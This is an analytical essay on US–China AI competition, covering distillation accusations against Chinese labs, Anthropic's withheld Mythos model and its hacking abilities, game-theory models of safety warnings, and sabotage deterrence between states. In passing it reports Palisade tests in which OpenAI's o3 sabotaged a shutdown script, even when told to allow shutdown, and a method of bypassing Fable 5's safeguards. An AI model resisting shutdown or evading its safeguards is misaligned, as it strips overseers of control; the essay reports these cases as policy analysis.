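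China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures. Chinese officials had reportedly made a similar argument in private talks in Chengdu in July. According to an American official cited in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, they called distillation a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

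This defence holds for the technique, but it does not address the charge that companies used fraudulent accounts and hidden resellers. The comparison with American companies is also imperfect because Chinese developers publish many of their models for anyone to download.

The companies have said less. Moonshot did not respond to Reuters about the summer's accusation. A year before the advisory, DeepSeek had given a detailed denial in the R1 paper, writing that V3's base model was trained only on ordinary web pages and e-books, some of which happened to contain answers from OpenAI's models. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that DeepSeek told the paper's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but that assurance did not mention Anthropic or Google.

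### How good is the evidence?

In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chen and Li (2026) complained that the advisory gave no evidence. The advisory does give details, such as which American models each Chinese company used and for what skills, but an outsider would need the American companies' account records to check them. The American companies also have a commercial interest in the outcome, since OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied Washington against cheaper Chinese models.

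Some of the dates in the allegations against DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But OpenAI did not release one of them, GPT-5, until August 2025, and Anthropic did not release another, Claude Sonnet 4.5, until the end of September. At least eight of the 12 came out after R1, so they could have influenced only later versions of DeepSeek's models. The agencies may have been careless with dates, and such an error does not show that the charge is false.

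The agencies also call the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek published that figure in December 2024, before most of the listed models existed. Buying such data would also have cost little. At $15 per million tokens, a typical price for Anthropic's mid-range models in 2025, ten billion tokens would cost $150,000. If the charge is true, the figure leaves out the much larger sum that American companies spent developing the models that were copied.

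Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents and other documents and found firmer evidence that Chinese researchers distil American models. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, for example, selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. Alibaba's researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller models. These researchers described their work openly, so their papers prove that the practice exists but not that companies ran secret campaigns.

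### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. An American official told Reuters that the US government sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

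Even a modest amount of copied text could improve a model. DeepSeek improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly four billion tokens, produced largely with its own models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used. But that count does not show how many of the exchanges were used to train a finished model or how much they improved it.

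Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI company Hugging Face who reviewed the R1 paper, could not completely rule out that DeepSeek had used OpenAI's examples. But he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that its method was probably good enough without them. The president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, acknowledged in April that distillers could not reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

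To measure the effect properly, a company would have to train the same model with and without the American models' answers and compare the results. None of the six companies has published such a test of its leading model, and a company that denied copying would have no reason to publish one.

### Companies, governments and the American lead

The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the distillation, but awareness would not make it a government operation. Reuters found that official documents encouraged distillation but did not tell companies to distil American models. A separate Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), found military researchers using outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Their work is the state's own conduct, but it does not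 show that the state directed the six companies.

When the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, it lied only if its officials knew that the accusations were true. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, may not have known either way. In Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026), she says she has not read the reports, but attributes China's progress to self-reliance and cooperation.

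American officials' statements about their country's lead are also hard to check. In June 2025 the White House AI adviser, David Sacks, said China might be three to six months behind. A year later he dismissed what he called the "Kimi Panic" and predicted that the United States would "continue to win" if it avoided unnecessary rules. Bessent warned that there was "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Sacks was arguing against regulation, while Bessent was calling the American lead critical as communities objected to new data centres. Both may have been sincere, but neither said how he would measure a lead.

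Chinese commentators object to the idea of a lead as well as to its supposed size. Global Times' *US 'China AI threat' narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (2025) argues that Washington treats any Chinese breakthrough as a threat, and that the American obsession with leading may be meaningless. Chen and Li cited data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, showing that Chinese models had been more widely used there than American ones for 19 weeks in a row. But a model's popularity partly reflects its price. A lead also depends on which models people compare, and outsiders cannot test unreleased ones.

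### Secretly worse answers

The agencies advised American companies to "subtly alter" their answers to suspected distillers. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that they wanted companies to do this without telling the user. The aim resembles the FBI's when it let Soviet agents have the formula for an unstable nerve gas. If a company knowingly gives a false answer and presents it as its model's best work, it is lying to the customer on its government's advice.

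Some of those customers would be innocent. If one account in 1,000 belonged to a distiller, and a detector caught 90% of distillers but also flagged 0.1% of honest users, about 53% of the flagged accounts would belong to honest users. Distillers may also be better than ordinary customers at spotting bad answers, since the agencies say Chinese companies use quality checks to detect such defences. Any errors that got past those checks could end up in models that hospitals or factories rely on.

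### What tests of a finished model can reveal

R1 had been downloaded 10.9 million times by September 2025, and anyone who had downloaded it could test DeepSeek's claims about its abilities. This makes it risky to exaggerate what a released model can do. A company can still get an inflated score if the test questions were in the model's training data. DeepSeek removed close matches to test questions from its training data but acknowledged that it could not rule out reworded versions. Testers can avoid this problem by writing new questions. They can also check some safety claims, including Kratsios's warning that distillation can strip away safeguards.

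It is hard to tell from a finished model how its developer made it. DeepSeek has not published its training data, and a model that calls itself ChatGPT might have learned to do so from web pages. An American company could get better evidence by planting harmless but distinctive errors in its model's answers to users it suspects of training their own models on them, then looking for the same errors in Chinese models released later. It would still have to rule out that the Chinese models had learned the errors from copies of those answers posted online.

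Testing a model cannot show which chips it was trained on, because a company could train the same model on H800s or on smuggled H100s. Investigators would need purchase records or access to data centres. A company that fears sanctions has good reason to refuse both, unless an agreement between the two governments limits what inspectors may do with the information.

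## The Mythos warning and the suspicion of safety talk

In April 2026 Anthropic warned that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. Outsiders can test a model once its developer has released it, but Anthropic was holding this one back. The available evidence supports the warning, but some people took it for an advertisement and others for a threat.

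### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would have to pay.

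Anthropic's researchers published technical details the same day in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a test of whether models could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

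More than 99% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found were still unrepaired, so Anthropic could not describe them without helping attackers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify. To partly remedy this, they published cryptographic hashes of some findings, which are short codes computed from a document that change if the document changes. Anthropic promised to publish each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's owner. Anyone could then check that Anthropic had already written it in April, and experts could check whether the flaw was real.

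Outside tests support the main claim. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert-level hacking tasks. It was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it did in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model could break into well-defended systems. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which draws on about 15 sets of cybersecurity tests, calls the model a major advance in turning known flaws into attacks.

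The claim about thousands of serious flaws had less support at first. Contractors had checked 198 of the model's reports by hand and given the flaw the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from that sample to the rest.

### A warning, a boast and a threat

Later in April Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing". According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), he compared the company to someone who announces a bomb and adds, "we will sell you a bomb shelter for $100 million". Anthropic was giving away $100 million worth of use of the model, but it planned to charge afterwards. As the head of a competitor, Altman also had a commercial interest. His accusation doesn't imply that the warning was false, since a true warning can also be good marketing.

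Many Chinese commentators believed the warning. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, found few who loudly doubted what the model could do. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic collecting "protection money" from companies whose values it approved of. A commentator writing as Cyber Zen Heart saw both real caution and a display of pricing power.

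China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about who would receive the protection. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies use much of the same software as Western ones, but Chinese security companies had no access to the model or its findings. Published fixes to open-source software would eventually protect Chinese users too, but attackers could study each fix to work out the flaw behind it and exploit that flaw against users who had not yet installed the fix.

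Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". He argued that China must develop an equivalent, according to OODA Loop's *China’s cybersecurity industry needs its own Mythos model, 360 founder warns*. OODA Loop's *China is getting more anxious about Mythos before Trump meets Xi* summarises a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. According to that report, by August officials in Beijing feared that the United States might use such models as offensive weapons, and asked why Anthropic was denying China access for normal purposes.

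Parts of Anthropic's April announcement may have reassured officials in Washington, but they also gave Chinese officials some grounds for this reading. Anthropic wrote that the new capabilities were another reason why the United States and its allies "must maintain a decisive lead in AI technology", and that it was discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with the American government.

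### Washington cuts off foreign users

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos for general use, with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company therefore switched off both models for everyone.

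Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter had not explained the security concern in detail. The company understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had exposed only minor, known flaws that other companies' public models could also find.

Washington eased the restrictions after about two weeks, letting Anthropic supply some "trusted" American firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive* (2026), and Anthropic restored access the next day. Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had never explained its decision.

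The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself. If a company keeps describing its product as a munition, he wrote, "eventually a government takes you at your word". That may be part of the explanation, but the administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and some observers saw the order as punishment.

Anthropic stressed danger in April and safety in June. The two messages were consistent, because Mythos Preview lacked the safeguards that Anthropic later built into Fable 5. But each also suited the company's interests at the time, so a suspicious listener could easily dismiss both.

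The order changed little for China, where Anthropic did not offer its models anyway, but it added to the impression of a blockade. The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*, published in August, mentions that Washington cut off foreign access but not that Washington restored it. The article also reports that Chinese officials were by then drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies in case Washington acted first.

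### Does talk of danger hide another motive?

In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li Yan (2026), of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations in Beijing, accepted that the model was powerful but described its restricted release as "an exclusive AI club" meant to preserve American leadership. Li concluded that China urgently needed AI technology it could develop and control itself. In the Global Times article on the "China AI threat", the researcher Lü Xiang had similarly predicted that American restrictions would force Chinese companies to speed up, though that article was about alleged threats from China, not the dangers of AI itself.

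Other Chinese sceptics do not question American motives. According to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), many people in China find warnings of an AI catastrophe remote and distinctly Western. The article suggests that Beijing could respond to an out-of-control AI system by shutting it down, cutting off the internet and detaining those responsible. Someone who trusts such measures can regard American researchers as sincere but mistaken.

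Some American writers are just as suspicious of China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argued that China would favour limits on AI partly because it intends to cheat. It expects American companies to obey the rules, they wrote, while the Communist Party ensures that Chinese companies do not. They also argued that China would gain if everyone else slowed down, because it is behind in the most advanced models and chips.

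Dodge and Hochberg cited China's record on trade agreements, German violations of the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet violations of arms treaties to support the charge of cheating. The secret Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the danger is real, but German and Soviet conduct is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders want from an agreement on AI.

The suspicion also applies equally to both countries. China would propose limits on AI whether it feared accidents or only wanted to catch up, and the American government would warn others to be careful whether it feared AI or only wanted to keep its lead. Their words alone therefore can't show their motives. Accepting inspectors would be better evidence, but Dodge and Hochberg think meaningful verification is almost impossible between adversaries, which leaves China with hardly any way to prove them wrong.

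Dodge and Hochberg accept that AI is dangerous. They cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when researchers had told it to allow the shutdown. They still conclude that the United States should go as fast as possible.

### Evidence of sincere concern

In 2015, years before OpenAI had a chatbot to sell, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", a remark quoted in Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts*. In 2023 he, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. By then all three had commercial interests, so Altman's 2015 remark is better evidence of sincerity.

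Prominent Chinese researchers joined the same statement. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) drew on dozens of interviews for *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, which traces Chinese concern to a small group of scientists in the late 2010s. Some of the country's best-connected experts now belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025. Singer and colleagues thought these experts seemed genuinely worried about catastrophe, but were less sure about the government, which they thought supported the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The association did not appear to be set up to test Chinese models itself.

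Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has taken part in unofficial talks between Chinese and American experts. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) wrote that many on both sides had similar concerns and that the talks covered loss of control, cyberattacks and biological risks. Xiao was arguing for more cooperation, but the account fits what Singer and colleagues found.

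The evidence of sincerity is therefore stronger for experts than for governments. It also does not rule out self-interest, since Anthropic can both fear what Mythos might do and profit from announcing it. Motive is a poor guide to whether a warning is true, so a rival will learn more from the evidence that comes with the warning.

### Why a true warning can speed up a rival

A warning can provoke a rival even if nobody doubts it. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), by Haotian Ding of Renmin University in Beijing, models how this happens between two AI laboratories. In the model, laboratory A may find verifiable evidence that its system is dangerous. If A publishes the evidence, outside defenders take precautions, such as repairing software. Laboratory B sees the warning and decides whether to speed up its own research, a response Ding calls "pursuit".

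The warning proves only that the danger exists. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so B also learns something about A's progress. The outcome depends on these quantities:

- *q* is the chance that A is advanced, given that it has found a danger.
- *u* is how likely B must think it that A is advanced before pursuit is worthwhile.
- *K*<sub>H</sub> and *K*<sub>L</sub> are what pursuit costs A if A is advanced and if it is not.
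- *b* is what A gains from giving a warning.
- *C* is the most that preparing a warning could cost A. The actual cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to *C*.

Suppose pursuit is worth 10 to B if A is advanced and nothing otherwise. The downside to B is 5 either way, including the added risk of rushing a technology B now knows to be dangerous. Pursuit is then worthwhile if the chance that A is advanced is at least 5 ÷ 10, so *u* = 0.5. Let *q* = 0.6, *K*<sub>H</sub> = 2, *K*<sub>L</sub> = 1, *b* = 2 and *C* = 5.

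If B never reacted to warnings, A would warn whenever the cost was below 2 (40% of the time), whether or not it was advanced. After a warning, there would be a 60% chance that A was advanced, so B would want to speed up. If B always reacted, an advanced laboratory would lose at least as much by warning as it gained. Only less advanced laboratories would warn, so B would have no reason to speed up.

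The stable outcome lies between these extremes. If B reacts with probability *x*, an advanced laboratory warns with probability (*b* − *K*<sub>H</sub>*x*) ÷ *C*, and a less advanced one with probability (*b* − *K*<sub>L</sub>*x*) ÷ *C*. Ding shows that when *q* is greater than *u*, *x* equals *b* ÷ *b*<sup>†</sup>, up to a maximum of 1, where

*b*<sup>†</sup> = *K*<sub>H</sub> + (1 − *q*)*u*(*K*<sub>H</sub> − *K*<sub>L</sub>) ÷ (*q* − *u*).

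In the example, *b*<sup>†</sup> = 2 + (0.4 × 0.5 × 1) ÷ 0.1 = 4, so the chance that a warning triggers pursuit is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Advanced laboratories that find a danger report it 20% of the time, and others 30% of the time. The chance that a warning comes from an advanced laboratory is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.12), or 50%. This equals *u*, so B gains nothing by reacting more often or less often.

Advanced laboratories stay silent more often because they have more to lose if B speeds up. B allows for this, so a warning leaves its estimate at 50% rather than 60%.

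If *q* is no greater than *u*, a warning triggers no pursuit. A fault that weak and strong systems share reveals little about progress, so a laboratory can report it more safely than an ability that only the best systems have.

The Mythos announcement doesn't cleanly test the model, because Anthropic also published performance scores. A week later OpenAI expanded its programme giving vetted users access to cybersecurity tools, but Ding notes that the public record can't show whether Anthropic's announcement influenced OpenAI's plans. There is better evidence that laboratories react to news of each other's progress. In 2026 OpenAI began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere.

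### Rewards and confidential reports

A government could pay laboratories to give more warnings. It could also let them report dangers to defenders without B finding out. The table extends the example to both policies. The payment raises *b* from 2 to 2.5. The confidential report is worth 1.75 to A instead of 2, because it reaches fewer defenders.

For the last row, suppose a public warning leads to precautions that cut the chance of an accident by three percentage points, a confidential report cuts it by two, and pursuit raises it by four. Ding uses the same figures in an example.

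| | Public warnings only | With a larger reward | With a confidential channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced laboratories that report a danger | 20% | 25% | 35% (25% publicly) |
| Other laboratories that report one | 30% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Chance that a public warning comes from an advanced laboratory | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that a public warning triggers pursuit | 50% | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Average cut in accident risk per danger found, in percentage points | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.87 |

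The larger reward produces more warnings but less safety, because it tempts more advanced laboratories to warn and B responds by speeding up more often. An official who checked only the number and accuracy of the warnings would think the policy was working. Some reward can still help. In this example a *b* of 1.5 is best and cuts the risk by 0.27 points, so a laboratory that gained less than 1.5 from warning would need some encouragement.

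The confidential channel works because an advanced laboratory can stop warning publicly if pursuit becomes too likely. By switching, it gives up 0.25 in benefits but avoids a loss of 2 whenever B would have reacted. It is therefore willing to keep using both channels only if B reacts to 12.5% of public warnings (0.25 ÷ 2).

Ding also found that warnings are sure to reduce accidents if A's only reason to warn is to avoid an accident that would harm A itself. A will then warn only when the precautions remove more risk than pursuit adds. This guarantee fails if A also benefits from publicity, because A may then warn for the attention. Altman's complaint is therefore partly justified even for a true warning, since a company that gains customers by describing a danger may do so even when silence would be safer.

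### Warnings between states

Most differences between governments and the laboratories in Ding's model make warnings less effective. Every warning in the model comes with proof, whereas a government that describes a danger in its own unreleased system usually asks its rival to take its word. The rival may dismiss the claim. Publishing hashes, as Anthropic did, would help only if the government later released the documents.

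A state also has more at stake than market share. If it fears that a rival will use a new system against it, catching up is worth more. Suppose pursuit is worth 12.5 to B instead of 10. Then *u* falls to 0.4, and the chance that a warning triggers pursuit rises from 50% to 71%.

Precautions may protect only one side, whereas in Ding's model a warning makes an accident less likely for both laboratories. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview to repair their systems, while Chinese companies learned of the danger without getting the tool. Zhou argued that this gave China a defensive reason to build its own.

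Confidential reports are also less useful between states. Ding's channel works because B never sees the message. But if the flaw is in B's own power grid, B has to receive the warning to act on it. An official alert channel between the two governments could keep the warning from the public, but B would still see it.

### When a government exaggerates the danger

Unlike Ding's laboratories, which can only withhold evidence, a government can also invent it. Whether or not it is wrong to exaggerate a system's alarming abilities, doing so can backfire at once if the rival concludes that the system must be very advanced and speeds up its own programme.

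Exaggeration also weakens later warnings. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system is seriously dangerous, and that the developer's government would warn of a serious danger 90% of the time. If the rival thinks this government would raise a false alarm only 10% of the time when there is no serious danger, a warning raises its estimate to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or 69%. If it has caught the government exaggerating and now puts the chance of a false alarm at 60%, the same warning raises its estimate only to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.48), or 27%. A rival that takes expensive precautions only when danger is more likely than not would act on the first warning and ignore the second, even if both were true.

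Even honest warnings can look exaggerated afterwards. If defenders repair the flaws in time and no major attack follows, sceptics can argue that the danger was never real. A government can answer them if it has kept dated evidence of what it found. This will be much harder if it has exaggerated before, because people who already regard safety warnings as a form of containment can cite that exaggeration as evidence.

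## The threat of sabotage and the reasons to hide progress

News of a powerful AI system may lead a rival to speed up its own research, or to attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed a way to manage the danger of attack. They thought no great power would stand by while a rival built superintelligence, AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. Under their proposal, each side would threaten to disable any project that looked like a bid for dominance. They thought open threats and agreed limits could make this arrangement stable, and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

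The sabotage could range from cyberattacks that spoil a training run to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that this sabotage is pre-emptive rather than retaliatory, since state B disables state A's project before A can use it. The clearest trigger they name is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. A state that started one might turn a small lead into an overwhelming one, or lose control of the result.

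The threat can keep the peace only if B can detect A approaching the trigger in time to act, and does not mistake a data centre that runs chatbots for a bid for dominance. A must know roughly what would provoke B and believe that B would carry out the threat. Each must be confident that the other has no second, hidden project. Nuclear deterrence requires less knowledge of this kind. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas progress towards superintelligence is a matter of degree.

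### Why the threat rewards secrecy

A state that openly stops its project gives up whatever it might have gained from it. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection by Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues, who argue that a state that races and is sabotaged loses much the same thing. If so, a state has little to lose by racing in secret.

Suppose a successful secret project is worth 10 more to A than stopping, and a sabotaged one costs A 1 in wasted investment. If *q* is the chance that B finds the project in time to sabotage it, the attempt is worth 10(1 − *q*) − *q* on average, which is positive if *q* is below 10 ÷ 11, or about 91%. If B added other penalties that raised A's loss from discovery to 10, this limit would fall to 50%.

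A can lower *q* by lying. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that a state in China's position might spread false information to look less advanced than it is. He thinks this would be rational, because it would help prevent sabotage, but also destabilising, especially if the United States detected it. Delaney reaches a similar conclusion about the United States in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). If American leaders expected China to attack and knew they would then back down, their best strategy might be not to race visibly.

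A government could also pass the limit without saying anything false. Delaney describes "salami-slicing", in which a government expands its data centres and training runs so gradually that no single step gives its rival a reason to act.

### How deceit could cause an attack

B could attack a harmless project or fail to stop a dangerous one. Let *F* be the harm to B from a needless attack and *M* the harm from a missed danger. If *p* is the chance that the project is dangerous, B does better to attack when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when *p* is above *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*). If a missed danger would be nine times as bad as a needless attack, B should attack whenever *p* is above 10%. Even if B's estimates were accurate, almost nine in ten of the projects it attacked could be harmless. The invasion of Iraq was an earlier war over weapons that turned out not to exist.

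Deceit can produce either mistake. If A successfully understates its progress, B may act too late. Suppose a recursion takes 12 months to produce superintelligence and B needs three months to prepare and carry out its sabotage. A then has to mislead B for nine months. If the recursion takes only four months, A has to mislead B for just one.

Secrecy about a harmless project can provoke an attack. Arnold imagines China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and American officials concluding that it is surging ahead. Suppose the officials think there is a 5% chance that the project is dangerous, and that a dangerous project would always hide its purpose. If 30% of harmless projects also hid their purpose, secrecy would raise the estimate to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.285), or 15%. That is above the 10% limit, so they would attack.

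A bluff meant to deter could have the same effect. Khrushchev's boasts about missiles encouraged an American build-up, but a government that accepted the logic of MAIM would respond to a similar boast about AI by trying to destroy the project. Suppose B again starts with a 5% estimate that A's project is dangerous, and thinks A would boast 40% of the time if it were and 15% of the time if it were not. The boast raises B's estimate to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.1425), or about 12%. A might be safer claiming to have finished a weapon than claiming to be close, because a rival that believes the weapon is ready may think it is too late to attack.

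States could also lie about sabotage. Delaney suggests that China might plant malicious code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. Either could make American commanders afraid to rely on their own systems. But if the claim were false, the United States might still retaliate for an attack that never happened.

The opposite error is to mistake a real threat for a bluff. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that had little consequence, so American officials might ignore a serious one. They would then continue a project they would have paused had they believed the warning, and China would have to attack or back down.

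Arnold also describes a spiral of fear. Each side reasons that it will be attacked if its rival thinks it is close to superintelligence, so it had better attack first. A state that has been hiding its progress has an extra reason to think this way, because it cannot be sure its rival still believes the lie.

### Can each side see enough?

Arnold's main objection to MAIM is that neither country could observe the other well enough to avoid these errors. Counting chips and data centres would miss advances in algorithms, model design and the use of data. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. A breakthrough might also happen too fast for intelligence agencies to detect in time, and the work is spread over many companies and sites.

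A spy who learns how advanced a rival's project is may also be able to steal its methods, so the rival has good reason to treat all spying as theft. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for the Chinese than for the Americans, because security at American companies is lax, although Chinese companies reveal a good deal by publishing their models.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence has these problems and that MAIM would reduce them. B would begin with minor disruption, explain what worried it and escalate only if A carried on. If A refused to talk and fortified its data centres instead, B would learn something about A's intentions. They answer the objection that a recursion might be over in days or weeks by saying that most projections give months or years.

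A race without declared threats would also be dangerous, but a threat of sabotage gives a state another motive for deceit, because it can learn from a published red line exactly which activity to hide. A vague red line makes it harder to know what to hide, but a cautious state may respond by hiding everything.

Critics also object to vague red lines. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that deterrence needs a clearly communicated limit and a credible threat, and that MAIM as first described falls short. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that ambiguity can deter too. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack.

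Gradual escalation better addresses Arnold's worry about false alarms, because a needless cyberattack that spoils one training run does much less harm than a needless missile strike. But it works only while minor sabotage is possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think deterrence could slow the most advanced projects for a time. They warn that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable.

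Delaney has put rough numbers on the whole argument, with the United States in the lead and China making the threats:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | About 70% |
| If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | About 60% |
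| All three | About 25% |

These are one analyst's judgements, and the last step depends partly on how leaders present a retreat. Delaney suggests that the United States might say it was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. That would be a lie if the real reason were fear of China, but it might help prevent a war.

Even if both countries held back, either might attempt a secret breakout. Delaney thinks the outcome would then depend on verification, because a government that cannot confirm its rival is holding back has a reason to cheat first.

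### Reassurance instead of threats

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states cannot trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Patell and Guest consider whether a state could earn such trust, using a model in which state A is about to gain a decisive advantage over state B. A is either aggressive or restrained, meaning that it does not want to use the advantage against B. Only A knows which it is. A sends a signal, and B decides whether to attack before A becomes too strong. If B does not attack, A gains the advantage and chooses whether to use it.

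Each side loses *c* in a war. If A uses its advantage, B loses *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. An aggressive A gains *V*<sub>D</sub> from using its advantage, and a restrained A gains nothing. Suppose *c* is 20, *V*<sub>B</sub> is 100 and *V*<sub>D</sub> is 50. Without a signal, B should attack if it thinks A is more than 20% likely to be aggressive (20 ÷ 100).

A restrained A needs a signal that an aggressive A would not copy. Spending money in advance does not work. A restrained state would pay up to 20, the cost of the war it avoids. An aggressive state would pay up to 70, because it avoids the war and also gains 50 later. Any sum large enough to deter an aggressive state is therefore more than a restrained state would pay.

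A penalty that A pays only if it breaks its promise is more useful. An aggressive A would still make the promise, because B would attack if A refused, so B cannot tell from the promise which type A is. But if the penalty is at least 50, even an aggressive A gains nothing by breaking its word, and B no longer needs to know A's type. A deposit that A gets back only if it keeps its promise works the same way.

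| Signal | Would an aggressive state copy it? | Could it restrain an aggressive state later? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Yes, and it would pay more than an honest state | No |
| Installment costs | Yes, for the same reason | No |
| Tying hands | Usually | Yes, if the penalty is at least 50 |
| Reducible costs | Usually | Yes, if the deposit is at least 50 |

Making the promise would show that A was restrained in only one case. An aggressive A might fear that B would catch up if A left its advantage unused. If that were worse for A than war, and the penalty were at least 70, an aggressive A would rather fight at once than make the promise.

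A large enough penalty is hard to find. A president who broke a promise to a foreign adversary might not lose many votes at home, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to cooperate with it later, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need their cooperation.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. But losing the chips, which would be an enormous loss today, might seem trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer. The United States might also recapture the chips by force, although it would have to do so at the same time as it attacked its rival.

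A government might also give up the ability to attack by building only AI systems that cannot design new weapons, or that refuse to. Its rival would have to check this for every system it knew about, and check that no others existed. Patell and Guest also discuss "active shields", weapons that fire only after the other side has attacked. When negotiating what should count as an attack, each side would favour a test that it privately knew how to fool. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be harder to fool, since it only needs to detect its location.

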